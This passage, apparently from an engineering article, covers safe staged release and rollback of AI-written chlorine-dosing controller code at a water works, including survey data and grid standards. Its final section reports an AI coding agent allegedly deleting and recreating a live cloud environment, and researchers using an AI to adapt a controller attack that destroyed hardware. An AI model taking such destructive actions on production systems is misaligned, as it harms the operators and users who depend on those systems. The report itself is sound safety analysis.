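SolutionStrength : REAL := 1.0;     (* before *)
SolutionStrength : REAL := 10.0;    (* after *)
```

The number in a declaration is only a starting value. An online change may leave the existing variable at 1.0, so the program keeps requesting ten times too much. The program text on the controller now matches the approved version, so the engineer has to compare the live values too to find the error.

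Renaming a variable can have the opposite effect. Say Job B averages the flow over ten minutes, and an agent renames `AvgFlow` to `FlowAverage` while tidying the code. The controller treats this as a new variable and starts it at zero, so the request drops to almost nothing and the guard falls back to the fixed dose.

Many programs set such averages in a routine that runs on the first scan after a start. On many controllers, an online change doesn't trigger that routine because the controller doesn't restart. A program can therefore pass every bench test that begins at power-up and still fail when an engineer loads it online.

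Timers need the same attention. If a low-chlorine alarm has counted six minutes of a ten-minute delay, and the new version shortens the delay to five, the alarm may sound at once. If the new version creates a fresh timer, the count restarts and the alarm sounds late.

Outputs can also jump when a new program takes over. At a flow of 110 cubic meters an hour, switching from the old program to Job B raises the request from 7.2 to 11 liters an hour. The guard spreads this increase over nearly four minutes. Without a guard, the new program should start from the current output and move gradually, which engineers call bumpless transfer. A jump probably won't damage a dosing pump, but suddenly moving a large steam valve can damage equipment.

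A planned stop is safer if the engineer can't say what every stored value will be after the change. It is also better for changes to data types or hardware settings, and when a sequence is halfway through. At the water works, staff can fill the tank to 3 meters, stop the well pump and the dosing, and supply the town with treated water from the tank. At the lowest flow, 20 cubic meters an hour, the level takes half an hour to fall to 2 meters. The stop also lets staff observe a start-up.

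Stopping and restarting a furnace or large reactor may be riskier than changing its control code while it runs. Engineers can wait for the next scheduled shutdown, or rehearse the online change on an identical controller with the same stored values.

### A way back

The engineer prepares the way back from the program in PLC-2, not from the project file:

1. Read out the program, its current values, the hardware settings and the firmware version just before the change.
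2. Compare the program with the last approved version and explain every difference, since one of them may be an undocumented repair.
3. Load the copy into the spare controller and run a few forced-input tests.
4. Have the duty engineer practice the whole restore without help from the author, and time it until the dose is correct.

An old backup can be dangerous even if it loads without errors. Before the plant diluted its chlorine solution, the fixed dose was 0.72 liters an hour. If the duty engineer restores a backup from that time today, the water gets a tenth of its intended chlorine. If the backup also predates the guard, nothing in the controller corrects the dose.

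Plants are more likely to have backup and recovery procedures than to test them. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals by SANS, a cybersecurity training and research organization. In the survey, 66 percent said their recovery planning included backup, recovery or failover procedures for OT, but only 33 percent said it included tests or simulations of recovery. In answer to another question, 16 percent said they never formally test their resilience plans. The survey was about cyberattacks, but a plant uses the same backups to undo a bad program.

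After a rollback, the water takes longer to recover than the code. Suppose the faulty version leaves 25 cubic meters of water in the tank with 3 grams of chlorine per cubic meter. The restored program sends in water with 1 gram per cubic meter, and the town draws water as fast as it arrives. If the tank mixes well, the chlorine above 1 gram per cubic meter falls to a tenth of its initial excess in about 48 minutes at a flow of 72 cubic meters an hour, but takes nearly three hours at 20.

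During that time, an operator who sees the high reading may cut the dose, which would later send underdosed water to the town. The release plan should therefore cover the water as well as the controller, and name who tests the water, who can order the tank drained and who informs the health authority.

Reloading the previous version of a program does not repair equipment that the faulty version damaged. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who switched refrigeration valves at an Israeli food producer to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The replacements didn't match the originals, so engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A faulty program that opened the same valves could do the same damage.

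### Running the plant by hand

During a restore, someone has to run the pump from its own panel. A card beside the pump can list the dose for each flow: 2 liters an hour at 20 cubic meters, 7.2 at 72 and 12 at 120. The operator reads the flow from the meter's own display, sets the pump and tests the water every half hour.

Hammer reports in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that intruders got into a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Staff took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. Hammer adds that US rules require gas pipeline operators to have a rehearsed fallback to manual operation.

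The SANS survey that Christopher presented on November 10 in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) suggests that few plants could sustain manual operation for long. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports that 15 percent of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent didn't know.

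Restoring one dosing program should take an hour or two, so many of the other 85 percent could probably manage for that long. The 40 percent who didn't know are more worrying, because a plant can find out with an exercise. In an earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, 56 percent of organizations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running. Having a plan is much easier than running safely for two days, so the two figures don't show a decline.

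Security leaders in the 2026 survey were more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker took over the office network, and 62 percent of them expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Only 58 percent of these leaders' tabletop exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to take part. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports SANS's advice to test the plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. It also reports that 68 percent of organizations depend on one or two key people, so some exercises should take place without them.

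### Where staged release breaks down

The test bench slowly stops matching the plant. Someone updates PLC-2's firmware after a fault, or replaces an input card, and nobody does the same on the bench. Job B then passes its factory test on a controller that differs from the plant's. An engineer can detect this by keeping a list of versions and settings for each system and comparing the two lists before each release. Replaying a day of recorded plant inputs through the bench and comparing its outputs with the plant's can reveal differences that aren't in the lists.

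NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires owners in the North American power grid to test certain changes before deploying them, either in a test environment that differs as little as possible from the production one or in production in a way that minimizes harm. They must also record the results, any differences between the two environments and how they accounted for those differences. Any plant could keep the same record with little effort.

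The rule covers only changes that affect cybersecurity controls, such as logins and network restrictions. The test has to show that those controls still work, but the rule doesn't require testing whether the control logic is correct.

The testing requirement also applies only to "high impact" systems, which a companion standard limits to systems at major grid control centers. A PLC in a power station is medium impact at most, so its owner must authorize such a change and verify the security controls as part of it, but doesn't have to test the change before putting it into production. The standard doesn't cover water works at all.

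The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved this version in March 2026 as one of 11 standards, and it takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Until then, CIP-010-4 applies, which also limits pre-production testing to high-impact systems but ties that testing to changes in a recorded baseline of software, network ports and security patches.

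Even NERC's rule lets owners skip the test in defined emergencies, such as a risk of injury or an imminent equipment failure. At the water works, the safest emergency change is usually to go back to the fixed dose, manual operation or the previous program. New code can then wait until daytime. If the plant can't wait, the engineer should still make the backup first and keep an operator at the pump. The change ticket should have an expiry date, because an emergency fix that works tends to become permanent. By that date, the code should have passed the stages it skipped or been removed from the controller.

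Staged release is hardest at plants with a single unit. Staff can restrict the hours and flows of a pump with an adjustable dose while they try new code, but a plant's only emergency valve either opens or stays shut. They can test such a valve during a scheduled shutdown, and may need to keep the old logic until then. If a plant cannot stop the equipment, limit it or run it manually, it has no safe way to try AI-written code on it.

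### The public record of accidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of AI-written control code causing a plant accident. The nearest case with industrial hardware is the Forescout experiment, described in OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), in which researchers used Claude to adapt an attack from one WAGO controller model to another and accidentally destroyed the hardware. They gave Claude considerable guidance, and no plant was involved.

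Outside industrial control, the closest parallel is a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. They said it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that an employee had misconfigured the access controls, that the event affected one service in one region, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

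Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it permission. But an accident report that lists only one cause would probably list access control. Accident statistics could omit the role of AI-written code in a plant accident in the same way, because an investigator who finds a wrong unit in a formula may record only a programming error.

The 3/n rule also cannot turn the absence of reports into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-written programs are running or how many failures go unreported. Plants may not know what their AI systems can do. In a separate 2026 SANS survey, 26 percent of operational AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26 percent, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). A plant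 that records which code an AI wrote, as Job B's review package does, can at least count its own runs and failures.
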